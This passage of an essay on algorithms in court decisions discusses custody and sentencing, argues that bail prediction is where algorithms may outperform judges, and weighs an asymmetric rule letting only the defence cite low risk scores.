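The two sides disagree less about custody than they seem to, because nobody can show that an algorithm is more accurate when people disagree about what a good childhood is. The same is true of how long a prison sentence should be. Huq's right to a better decision is of little use until someone settles what "better" means.

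Their main disagreement is over bail. The stakes are high, but part of the decision is a prediction, and the evidence from New York and the mid-Atlantic city suggests that an algorithm can make that prediction better than most judges. Proposed rules in India would nevertheless bar AI from assessing bail risk. That would protect defendants from faulty scores, but it would also take away a good argument for release from low-risk defendants whom a judge is about to jail by mistake. A court could instead let the defence use a low score to argue for release, but forbid the prosecution from using a high one to argue for detention. That rule would suit people who want human judges mainly as a protection against the state, but not those who worry most about the crimes that released defendants commit.
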